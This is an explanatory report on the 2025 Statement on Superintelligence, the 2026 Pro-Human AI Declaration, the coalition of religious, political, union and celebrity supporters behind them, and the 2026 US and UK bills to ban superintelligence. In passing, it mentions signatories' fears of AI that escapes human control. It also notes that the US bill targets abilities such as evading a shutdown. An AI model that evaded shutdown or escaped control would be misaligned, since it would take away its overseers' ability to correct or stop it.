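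Keeping the statement to one sentence probably helped with recruitment, since each extra claim gives a potential signatory something to reject. Mowshowitz reports that Nate Soares of MIRI would have written a different statement but signed this one to avoid quarrelling over small differences. The introduction is broader, listing dangers from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to human extinction, so people with very different fears could each see their concerns included.

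The institute wanted signatories from outside science. Max Tegmark, its president at the time, told O'Brien that earlier arguments about AI had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds". He wanted to stigmatise the race to superintelligence until the US government stepped in, and that would take support from people who influence voters and politicians. O'Brien describes including Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck as an attempt to appeal to Trump's movement. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore may have mattered more in Washington, since he was one of Trump's earliest supporters and advisers, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

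Other signatories gave the list political balance. Susan Rice had been President Obama's national security adviser, and the retired admiral Mike Mullen had led the Joint Chiefs of Staff under presidents of both parties. Paolo Benanti advises the Pope on AI. Some of the celebrities already had links to AI. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak had signed the pause letter, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt is married to a former member of OpenAI's board. Prince Harry and Meghan, who campaign on online safety, drew most of the headlines.

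The institute's release counted Beatrice Fihn among five Nobel laureates at the launch, which slightly inflated her credentials. The 2017 Peace Prize went to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which she led, not to Fihn personally. She still brought rare experience in getting a technology prohibited, because her campaign had helped win a UN treaty banning nuclear weapons.

The institute released the Statement on 22 October 2025, together with a survey that Bryson Gillette had finished about two weeks earlier. Bloomberg Law published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) the same day. Without the survey, the list of famous names could have looked like an elite cause, and the names brought the survey more coverage than it would have attracted on its own. Transformer described the public as "broadly in agreement with the celebrity signatories".

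The combination also encouraged exaggeration. Tegmark said in the release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5 per cent who wanted development as quickly as possible, but the rest included people content with normal business processes. A more accurate figure would have been 64 per cent, the share who opposed developing it now.

### From hundreds of signatures to 65,000

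The launch release named a few dozen people and mentioned "hundreds of others". Once the public could sign, the total rose quickly:

- It passed 15,000 on the first day.
- It stood at 32,214 when Mowshowitz wrote about the Statement.
- It was above 50,000 when the Center for AI Safety covered it in a newsletter.
- It was close to 65,000 around the end of October, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

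By then the institute counted eight Nobel laureates and seven former members of Congress from both parties among the signatories. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had also signed, but none of those companies' chief executives had.

It is unclear how carefully anyone checked the 65,000 names. People could sign on the institute's own website or through Ekō, an online campaigning organisation that says it has 23 million members. In a forum post from launch day, *Statement on Superintelligence*, plex (2025) guessed that Ekō did less checking and that its signatures counted towards the total. If the guess is right, signatures from three in every thousand Ekō members would have been more than enough to reach 65,000. The total therefore shows that the organisers could reach a large audience, but it is weak evidence of how common the view is.

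The institute had reason to be careful, because in 2023 the pause letter briefly carried false signatures, including those of China's president, Xi Jinping, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who opposed it. The final number of signatures is also uncertain. Struckman and Kupiec reported over 50,000 within two months, while Gizmodo later reported more than 33,000. The higher number may include signatures that the institute had received but not yet verified.

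Such errors matter less for the famous signatories, because many of them supplied comments for the launch or spoke about it in public. Their support is also what makes the Statement unusual.

### Who did not sign

The most important non-signatories are the heads of the leading AI companies. Tegmark wrote to the chief executives of all the major US developers but did not expect them to sign. His explanation, which he gave to O'Brien, was that they felt an "irresistible pressure" to keep going so that a competitor would not overtake them. Altman and Amodei have both said that they want to build very powerful AI for its benefits, which is reason enough to refuse. Gizmodo reports that the Statement still included comments from prominent people in AI who had not signed.

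The policy analyst Dean Ball objected to the Statement's first condition. He said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence, but he could not see how existing research would continue in practice under a prohibition that lasted until the technology was safe. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, because he had assumed that the drafters added the condition as a compromise to attract people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubts that Ball would have stayed silent about a permanent ban.

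Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter, in line with the administration's view. The week before the launch, David Sacks, who led the administration's AI policy, had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering for discussing the risks of AI. The organisers had recruited several of Trump's allies but had not persuaded his technology advisers.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

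The institute next tried to turn a list of individuals into an alliance of organisations. After a trial meeting in Manhattan, it brought about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans. The Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026) dates the event to 26–28 January 2026. Nguyen reports that guests, who included church leaders, conservative academics, union officials and progressive organisers, did not know who else was coming until they entered the room.

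Tegmark had invited the participants who spoke to Nguyen. He had also talked for several months with Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, who could not attend but helped draft the text. By the time of the meeting, the institute employed staff to work with religious communities and labour unions. The programme lists people from the American Civil Liberties Union and the conservative Heritage Foundation, along with many from AI safety groups and a dozen of the institute's employees.

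Nobody from the AI industry was invited. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's futures programme, said this was deliberate, because companies' size and money tend to make their views dominate any discussion they join. According to Richardson, in *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre opened the meeting by accusing the companies of a "race to replace" human workers and relationships. Aguirre asked participants to agree on a declaration before they left.

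Even the least popular principle won the approval of 94 per cent of the guests. One of the principles was a prohibition of superintelligence almost identical to the Statement's. But the institute had chosen the guests, so the vote is weak evidence of what their wider communities think. *AI Principles* reports a February poll, run by the institute with Tavern Research, in which 69 per cent of likely voters agreed with the same prohibition. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) used the results to promote the declaration.

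*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published on 4 March, contains 33 principles on human control of AI, monopolies and concentrated power, childhood and family life, personal freedom, and the legal liability of AI companies.

News reports counted 34 principles, probably because the version from New Orleans listed one twice. Most have little to do with superintelligence. They include safety tests for chatbots, labels on AI-generated content, privacy rights and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

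This breadth made sense for recruitment. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk below job losses and damage to human relationships (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A teachers' union or a parents' group can join a campaign about children and chatbots without first deciding whether AI might cause extinction.

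By late 2026 the declaration had signatures from 908 individuals and 313 organisations. The organisations matter because they have members, staff and political contacts. Weingarten told Nguyen that her union could exert only limited pressure on its own, but that an alliance with other unions, religious groups and political opponents would make legislators nervous.

Signing the declaration is weaker evidence of support for a ban than signing the Statement, because the prohibition is one of the declaration's 33 items. Signatories to the New Orleans text were asked to agree only with "the spirit" of the principles. That may explain why Mustafa Suleyman signed even though he leads Microsoft's work on what he calls humanist superintelligence. He may also believe his more limited systems fall outside the prohibition.

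Ekō has since opened a second sign-up page for the general public, which asks only for a name, an email address and a country. According to Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the organisers asked Ekō to help create the largest public campaign on AI in history. The form for organisations and prominent individuals asks for a work email address where possible, so that the institute can verify them.

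Aguirre also co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition with the businessman Frank McCourt and others. It has more than 50 member organisations on four continents and works on shared policy proposals, alternative AI systems and cooperation among countries other than the United States and China. By September 2026 the institute had added a Pro-Human Assembly to its projects.

Its demands have also become more specific. In September 2026 Aguirre asked every country to license AI systems before companies develop them and again before release, to make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and to exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements. He also wanted a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly makes itself more capable. These proposals partly answer Ball's complaint that the Statement lacked a workable policy, though each would still need detailed rules.

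### Is the coalition a product of donors?

The Future of Life Institute has far more money than most campaign groups. The Independent mentions that Musk was an early donor. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the institute digital tokens valued at about $665 million at the time. It now has more than 35 full-time staff. It also funds other organisations, including the publisher of Transformer, which disclosed the funding in its report on the Statement.

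Some of the money pays for advertising, including "Protect What's Human", an $8 million campaign that the institute began in early 2026 for voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* repeats the institute's explanation for choosing those states, which was that AI was already affecting their economies. All five also had a US Senate election that November. As a charity under US tax law, the institute could advertise about AI but could not support or oppose a candidate.

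Critics see these sums as evidence of a manufactured movement. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt has long argued that a few wealthy donors built the network of groups that warn about AI. OpenAI raised a similar suspicion in 2025, when it subpoenaed Encode, a small advocacy group, and asked about links to Musk. Encode said he did not fund it. An Encode staff member was later on the programme in New Orleans.

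The institute's control over the text supports part of the charge. It wrote the declaration's preamble itself and published it unchanged. It also chose the participants, commissioned the polls it cites as proof of public support, and asked Ekō to gather signatures.

Participants reply that money cannot create this kind of agreement. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's programme who attended the meeting, told the group that nobody could engineer a pro-human movement and that a declaration could only inspire one. Javorsky cited the February poll as a check on whether the participants spoke for anyone else. That poll is weak support because the institute helped run it. Neutral pollsters have found demand for more regulation, which is better evidence, although that demand does not extend to a ban on superintelligence.

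The unions also acted independently. Weingarten's federation had written its own rules for AI in schools before it worked with the institute. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest US union federation, endorsed the declaration's spirit but added its own statement, which asked for stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection and a say for workers in how companies develop AI. The statement also warned against treating AI adoption as inevitable. The Future of Life Institute at first wrongly told The Verge that the whole AFL-CIO had signed the declaration, and The Verge later issued a correction.

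## What brings rivals to the same cause, and what divides them?

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence often have conflicting reasons for wanting one. An adviser to the Vatican fears that machines will take over moral decisions, evangelical pastors want the United States to win the AI race without building anything it cannot control, and trade unions want to protect their members' work. Such people can all support the Statement on Superintelligence because it does not specify how a ban would work or who would enforce it. Similar alliances formed against the nuclear arms race in the early 1980s and against human cloning around 2002. Both won a vote in the House of Representatives, but neither got its measure into federal law.

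### Religious leaders

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan monk who advises the Vatican on AI, makes the fullest religious case for the Statement. He argues in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence* that human intelligence includes wisdom and moral reasoning, qualities of the soul that he believes no computation can reproduce. In his view, people who hand grave decisions to a machine give up a responsibility that only humans can bear. He wants AI to remain a tool that "never becomes a master".

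Benanti repeats both of the Statement's conditions, but most of his essay is about other issues. He would forbid machines from making lethal decisions in war, courts or hospitals, and would give people a right to live free of AI. He also objects to mass surveillance, addictive design, the neglect of data workers, and AI's use of energy and water. A ban on superintelligence would solve almost none of these problems.

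Benanti's reasoning worries some people who share his conclusion. One reader commented under the essay that belief in a "divine spark" could lead people to assume that AI will never be creative enough to be dangerous. The same reader, unlike Benanti, did not want to rule out rights for AI, in case machines turn out to be able to suffer. These disagreements don't affect whether someone can sign the Statement, but they would matter to anyone deciding which systems a ban should cover.

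Pope Leo XIV has not gone as far as his Church's adviser. According to Decode39's *The AI encyclical is a compass for the unknown*, his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, warns that humanity "must neither be replaced nor surpassed" and argues for freeing AI from the logic of profit and efficiency. The Verge reports that the document does not mention AGI or superintelligence. A Catholic could use the Pope's principle to argue for a ban, but the Pope does not call for one in the encyclical. The Vatican has also partnered with Anthropic, whose chief executive rejects a pause.

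Evangelical leaders close to President Trump fear uncontrollable machines but support rapid progress. In May 2025 Johnnie Moore, Samuel Rodriguez and other Christian leaders sent him a letter, published as the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025). They did not want the AI revolution to slow down, and wrote of the AI race, "We must win." They asked for an advisory council that would include people of faith and consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. The only AI they opposed was "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control".

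TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* notes that Rodriguez spoke at Trump's first inauguration and that Moore had served on his evangelical campaign board. In their letter, they called Trump "the AI President" and told him that Divine Providence had chosen him to guide the technology. Since they knew Trump, some of their enthusiasm for winning may have been tactical.

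When Moore signed the Statement in October, he repeated the line about uncontrollable machines almost word for word, this time to support a prohibition rather than to ask for advice. Hardin reports that he also called superintelligence dangerous, immoral and "completely unnecessary". The other leaders who signed the May letter had asked for much less than a ban, so their signatures are not evidence that they support one.

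### Former officials and celebrities

Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral, are the best-known former officials on the list, but Hardin's launch release includes no comment from either of them. Their careers suggest that they joined out of concern for national security, though this is a guess.

Two less famous officials did give reasons. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on arms control in Obama's White House, wrote that developers must not release a technology that could be smarter than humanity and just as lethal until they know it cannot escape control. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, pointed out that AI researchers were warning of extinction while technology leaders built bunkers. Both treat superintelligence like a weapon, dangerous enough to call for caution even if disaster is uncertain.

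Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, thinks AI could advance human rights and reduce inequality, but that the pursuit of superintelligence threatens "the very foundations of our common humanity". She wants AI to serve dignity and justice, a much broader aim than preventing a machine from escaping.

Prince Harry's comment was broader still. He wrote that AI should "serve humanity, not replace it" and that progress depends on "how wisely we steer". Almost anyone could agree with that, including the head of an AI company. Stephen Fry argued more specifically that people can get the most from AI without superintelligence, which he said would be a power that nobody could understand or control.

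Joseph Gordon-Levitt had a different objection. He wants AI that cures diseases and strengthens national security, but not AI that imitates people, grooms children and makes "zillions of dollars serving ads". He claimed that technology companies mean the second kind when they talk about superintelligence. According to Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development*, he had already written a newspaper article against Meta's chatbots. Those chatbots are far below superintelligence, so the prohibition he signed would not apply to them.

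Fry, Moore and the historian Yuval Noah Harari all called superintelligence unnecessary, and several other signatories contrasted it with useful tools for medicine. Besides the demand itself, they share the belief that society can have most of AI's benefits without building a machine that surpasses everyone. This belief explains how the musician will.i.am could sign even though, as BreakingNews.ie's *Harry and Meghan join call for ban on development of AI superintelligence* mentions, he uses AI to make music. Dario Amodei of Anthropic disputes the belief, arguing that a halt would delay cures.

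### The populist right, the left and the unions

Steve Bannon is concerned about who has power over ordinary Americans. In May 2026 he and more than 60 other Trump supporters wrote to the president asking for the government to vet and approve AI models before release. According to The Daily Beast's *MAGA Revolt as 60 Rebels Gang Up to Confront Trump*, the conservative group Humans First led the effort. The signatories objected to "unelected elites" who experiment on the public and feared the use of unsafe models in the military, nuclear weapons systems and finance. Bannon has also warned that businesses will replace workers with AI.

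The letter shows that Bannon's support for the Statement was not an isolated act, but it does not include a call for a ban. Its terms would allow the sale of a superintelligent system if the government approved it. Glenn Beck, the other prominent conservative broadcaster who signed the Statement, has for many years warned his audience about machines that surpass people. Hardin's release contains no comment from him.

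Senator Bernie Sanders also objects to the power of technology billionaires and the loss of jobs, but his remedies are very different. In October 2025 his staff on the Senate committee for health and labour estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. The estimate is weak because they used ChatGPT to produce it, but it explains his priorities. He proposed a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay and a tax on companies that replace workers with machines, though few of Bannon's allies would vote for either measure.

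Unions joined the coalition mainly through *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026. Its preamble describes a "race to replace", in which machines first replace people as "creators, counselors, caregivers and companions" and then in most jobs. Members of the signing unions do several of these kinds of work. The American Federation of Teachers represents teachers and school staff. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, went on strike in 2023 partly to stop film studios from copying performers' faces and voices without consent or pay. AI can already draft lessons and imitate voices, so both unions can see a threat without believing in superintelligence.

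### How one sentence can unite them

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described an incompletely theorised agreement in 1995, in work on how judges reach decisions together. People with different moral theories often agree on a particular outcome, and they can act on it if they leave the theories aside. Two judges can give the same verdict protecting a speaker, one because free speech helps people find the truth and the other because the government must respect individual autonomy.

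Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI policy to help researchers who worry about present harms cooperate with those who worry about far more advanced AI. They think this kind of agreement is most useful when the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a success. One of their current examples is military AI, because campaigners with near-term and long-term fears had already worked together on it.

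The Statement meets both conditions, at least for its signatories. Benanti and a secular computer scientist will not settle whether intelligence requires a soul, but both think the companies are moving too fast to wait for an answer. Stix and Maas acknowledge that urgency is a judgement others may reject. Someone who expects superintelligence in 50 years has more time to argue about principles and less reason to sign.

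Stix and Maas also warn about three weaknesses. An agreement can be brittle because nobody has explored where it would break down. It can end a discussion too early, when more talk might have led both sides to a better policy. People may also agree on a principle too vague to lead to any action. In Stix and Maas's example, officials could carry out a certification scheme that names its safety tests, but the principle that developers should "ensure responsible AI development" could mean almost anything.

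The Statement falls between those two examples. It names an action, a prohibition, but each of its main terms leaves a decision open.

| Words in the Statement | What they leave open | How its supporters differ |
|---|---|---|
| "prohibition" | Whether a national law or a treaty would impose it | Benanti wants binding treaties, while Moore's 2025 letter urged America to win the race |
| "superintelligence" | Which systems count | Fry fears a power beyond human understanding, while Gordon-Levitt objects to products that imitate people |
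| "safely and controllably" | Whether safety includes social harm | Wolfsthal is concerned with escape from control, while Robinson is concerned with rights and equality |
| "strong public buy-in" | How the public would consent | Bannon's letter would leave approval to the government, while unions want workers to have a say |

The text also gives no reason for the ban, sets no penalty for breaking it and does not mention other kinds of AI. Two signatories could therefore support opposing bills and both claim to be following the Statement.

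The advocacy coalition framework explains why some alliances last and others don't. The political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed it in the 1980s and 1990s to study disputes that run for a decade or more. They divided people's beliefs into three levels:

- Deep core beliefs are basic values, such as how to weigh liberty against equality. They almost never change.
- Policy core beliefs apply those values to one subject. They include how serious a problem is and who should have authority over it.
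- Secondary beliefs concern details, such as the size of a fine, and people give them up most easily.

A coalition in this sense is a group of people who share policy core beliefs and coordinate their work over time. People who only want the same outcome on one occasion may separate afterward. Sunstein's idea explains how rivals can sign the same sentence for different reasons, while the framework predicts that they need some common beliefs to keep working together.

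The Statement's supporters share part of a policy core. They think superintelligence is a serious danger and that companies should not decide alone whether to build it. But they disagree about who should decide instead, which the framework treats as an equally basic question. The framework would therefore predict that they split into smaller groups around different authorities, such as the president, state governments, an international body or organised labour.

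Bannon's May letter fits this prediction, since it came from one political camp and appealed to the president. But two months earlier he had supported the Declaration together with progressives, unions and faith groups, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). The coalition is also only about a year old, which is too young to test a theory about decades.

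### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Like the Statement, this proposed freeze was easy to explain, and people could support it for different reasons. Pacifists opposed nuclear weapons altogether, doctors warned about the effects of a nuclear war, and some former officials thought both countries already had more than enough warheads. In 1983 the US Catholic bishops backed a halt in a pastoral letter.

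The nuclear freeze campaign had wide public support. Around a million people attended a rally in New York in June 1982. That autumn, voters approved freeze measures in nine of the ten states that held a statewide vote. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, although amendments had weakened it. Three weeks later the House voted to fund the MX, a new nuclear missile. Some members supported both, so they could tell voters they favoured a freeze without giving up a weapon.

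The Senate rejected the freeze resolution in October 1983. President Reagan also worked to divide the campaign's potential supporters. In his "evil empire" speech in March 1983, he urged the National Association of Evangelicals not to support a freeze. He argued that it would reward the Soviet military build-up and offered weapons cuts instead, which sounded better than a halt. Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze, lost 49 states in the 1984 presidential election, mostly for other reasons.

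After that defeat, activists disagreed about whether to concentrate on elections, laws to stop weapons tests or direct protest, and the campaign merged with another peace group in 1987. That year Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles. Some historians credit the peace movement with pushing Reagan towards negotiation, while others give more weight to Gorbachev or to the American build-up. The freeze never became law, but the campaign for it may have made an agreement more likely.

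An earlier campaign had a narrower target than the freeze and more success. Stix and Maas recount that technical and social scientists in the 1950s and 1960s worked against missile defense systems because these could speed up the arms race. The scientists agreed on concrete goals, kept in touch with officials and Soviet scientists, and prepared the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. They had far fewer supporters than the freeze, but they had already settled many of the details a government would need.

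### The alliance against human cloning

Opponents of human cloning came from both ends of American politics. Religious conservatives objected to research that created and destroyed embryos. On the left, the activist Jeremy Rifkin and dozens of other progressives feared that companies would treat human life as a product, and some feminists worried about the risks to women who supplied eggs. In July 2001 the House passed a complete ban on human cloning, 265 to 162.

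Nearly everyone in Congress wanted to prevent the birth of a cloned baby, but members disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research, which scientists hoped would lead to treatments. One Senate bill would have banned both, and another would have banned only cloning to produce a baby. Neither had enough votes in 2002, and many supporters of the complete ban would not accept the narrower one because it would have given research cloning legal approval. The House passed a complete ban again in 2003, but the Senate again did not. Congress has never banned human cloning, although several states have. In 2005 the United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against it.

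The closest equivalent for AI is the dispute over systems just below superintelligence. A law that banned only superintelligence would leave companies free to build expert-level AI, which could replace many workers. Unions might refuse to support such a law if they thought it gave expert-level AI official approval. Extending the ban to expert-level AI would lose supporters who want to use those systems for medical research. A majority of the Senate could therefore oppose superintelligence and still fail to pass a ban.

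The comparison with cloning has limits. Cloning a baby promised little profit, whereas companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI and would fight a ban much harder. But AI does not divide the parties as clearly as abortion does, and abortion shaped the argument about embryos.

### Treaties, regulators and jobs

Enforcement abroad is the coalition's hardest problem. Benanti would enforce "binding international treaties and red lines" through independent oversight. The 2025 evangelical letter and Bannon's 2026 letter appeal instead to American strength, and Bannon's signatories wrote that "America First" means protecting Americans first. A nationalist could accept a bargain with China that both sides can verify, since Reagan made one with the Soviet Union, but would find it much harder to accept an international agency with power over American laboratories.

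The coalition includes both left and right, but its members disagree less about regulation in general than that mix suggests. Conservatives often oppose new rules for business, but many religious conservatives have defended states' right to regulate AI. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from doing so. The National Association of Evangelicals' *Faith Leaders Oppose Federal Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence* warned that states could not then develop their own safeguards as AI entered schools, workplaces, hospitals and homes. Walter Kim, the association's president, also signed the Statement.

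A group can oppose that proposal without supporting a ban. In November 2025 the Word & Wisdom Coalition (2025), which includes Latino evangelicals and a Mormon women's group, urged Congress to leave state AI laws alone. Its leaders wrote that AI, like fire and language, should be used wisely, and that they were asking Congress "neither to halt progress nor unleash chaos".

Supporters of regulation also disagree about which level of government should regulate AI. Bannon's group wants federal approval of new models, while these faith leaders want states to remain free to act. These aims are compatible, and the National Association of Evangelicals thinks both levels have a role. But if Congress offered a ban on superintelligence in return for an end to state AI laws, groups that want to protect children from chatbots could lose more than they gained.

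Job losses worry nearly every part of the coalition. The evangelical letter warned against "a world where work is no longer necessary", which is close to the unions' fear. But the coalition's members disagree about the remedy. Unions want more bargaining power, and Sanders wants shorter hours and a new tax. The evangelical signatories described themselves as "pro-economic prosperity" and asked for no labour laws. A ban on superintelligence avoids this dispute, but it would do little for workers whose employers replace them with less capable systems.

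### Does talk of superintelligence distract from present harms?

Some of the strongest critics of AI companies do not want to join this coalition. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded an independent AI research institute, and the linguist Emily Bender wrote a response to the pause letter with two co-authors. They argued that fear of imagined future minds distracted from the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. They asked for transparency and accountability instead. Later that year, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar case in *Scientific American*.

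The critics also think talk of extinction helps AI companies. They argue that a product that might end the world sounds extremely powerful, which can attract investors, and that a future problem requires no change today. A 2023 *Nature* editorial similarly called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. *Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. That is a reason to discuss extinction, but it doesn't settle how much attention the subject should take from other problems.

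*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions both steps of the argument that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, which then distract people from its present harms. ChatGPT's success may instead have caused the investment, which may then have increased concern about extinction. More investment could also draw attention to AI's present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk distracts individuals from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about either catastrophic risks,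 immediate harms or benefits, and the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how serious it would be. The table shows how much the catastrophic headlines changed the average ratings.

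| Rating | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, inconclusive |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, inconclusive | +0.07, inconclusive |
| Seriousness of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, inconclusive |

"Inconclusive" means that the change could easily be due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many hypotheses they tested. Headlines about catastrophe made people think AI more capable of causing one, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. Only the 0.42-point drop in the second experiment supports the critics. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the correction, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Even people who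 read about catastrophe thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

The results are good evidence against the idea that people who start to fear extinction stop caring about bias or false information. However, the participants were paid volunteers who answered right after reading a few headlines. Years of such coverage might have a different effect.

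The experiments also cannot test the critics' more important claim, that warnings about extinction divert institutions from other problems. A person can worry about two things at once, but a Senate committee can hold only so many hearings and a foundation has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the effects on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention remain an open question. Researchers could compare how legislators and donors divided their time and money before and after these warnings became common.

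The Declaration is some evidence that the two causes can help each other. Its organisers wanted a ban on superintelligence, and to win allies they adopted demands on chatbots, privacy and corporate liability. A critic could reply that the organisers would drop these demands first if Congress offered a deal on superintelligence alone. Stix and Maas, writing before this dispute became so public, warned that groups competing for officials' attention may all lose influence, because officials begin to see them as rival interest groups.

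### Does a more specific demand lose supporters?

The number of supporters has fallen as demands have grown longer. Tens of thousands of people signed the one-sentence Statement, while about 900 people and 300 organisations signed the much longer Declaration. Bannon's letter, which asked for a specific executive order, had just over 60 signatures. But the organisers invited different people and checked signatures differently, so the totals do not show how many people a detailed demand puts off.

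The Declaration also widened the coalition in one respect, by bringing in unions, parents' groups and other organisations. A longer text can attract people when each new item gives some group a reason to join. It is more likely to lose them when the new details settle a question they disagree on, such as who enforces a ban. In the cloning dispute, the alliance could not expand once senators had to decide whether the ban covered medical research.

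Some organisations had reservations even about the general principles of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The Project Liberty Institute, which works on how people can control their data and technology, signed with a note that the provisions on legal liability and competition "will need elaboration". The AFL-CIO Tech Institute added its own demands for workers. Both reservations concern subjects on which a law would have to be precise, and precise rules would cost somebody money.

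Stix and Maas advise groups to agree on concrete policies so that their agreement leads to action. Following this advice would be difficult for a coalition as mixed as this one, because a concrete policy would force its members to choose between the authorities they trust. The organisers could reduce the difficulty by keeping the measure narrow. Mowshowitz refused to sign the pause letter but later signed the Statement because it was narrow.

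## Have the coalitions changed laws or elections?

No country has banned superintelligence, and the two bills that would do so made little progress in 2026. The American bill was still in committee after the November elections, and the British one missed the date set for its first full debate. Supporters of AI regulation have done better at defending existing rules. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In the 2026 midterms Democrats won both houses of Congress, and local voters approved about 33 restrictions on data centres. There is little evidence that fear of superintelligence decided either result.

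### The American and British bills

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Five days later Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) connects both bills to fears that increasingly powerful systems will escape human control.

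| | US bill | UK bill |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Casar, a Democrat | Sobel, Labour |
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity | AI that can seriously damage national security by disabling state authorities |
| Limits on other AI | A pause above 10²⁵ operations until a regulator has set rules | A ban on automating AI research, precautions against dangerous skills, and monitoring of computing power |
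| Maximum penalty for a person | 20 years in prison | Life in prison |
| Maximum penalty for a company | Forced closure | £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Status in November 2026 | In committee in both houses | No second reading |

The American bill is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Sanders had previously asked for a pause, but Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

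Sanders and Casar use two definitions, and a system needs to meet only one of them. The second covers AI able to plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity", which is close to what many of the Statement's signatories fear. The first is much broader. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a new model, Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI. If a regulator agreed with him, the first definition could ban a product already in use.

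The pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That limit is ten times the one in MIRI's draft treaty, so companies could still train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1. But it is low by the standards of the leading companies, since outside estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

A new cabinet-level department would review advanced models at every stage. It would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading a shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Sanders and Casar compare the prison sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They would make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban through international agreements and export controls.

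ITIF (2026), a think tank that promotes innovation, called the bill "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Systems well short of superintelligence might provide most of those benefits, so ITIF's argument is stronger against the pause than against the ban.

### How the British bill would work

The campaign group ControlAI wrote the British bill, and its *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, with helping. The details here come from ControlAI's May 2026 draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, and may differ from the final text before Parliament. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes a nearly identical definition from the bill Sobel introduced.

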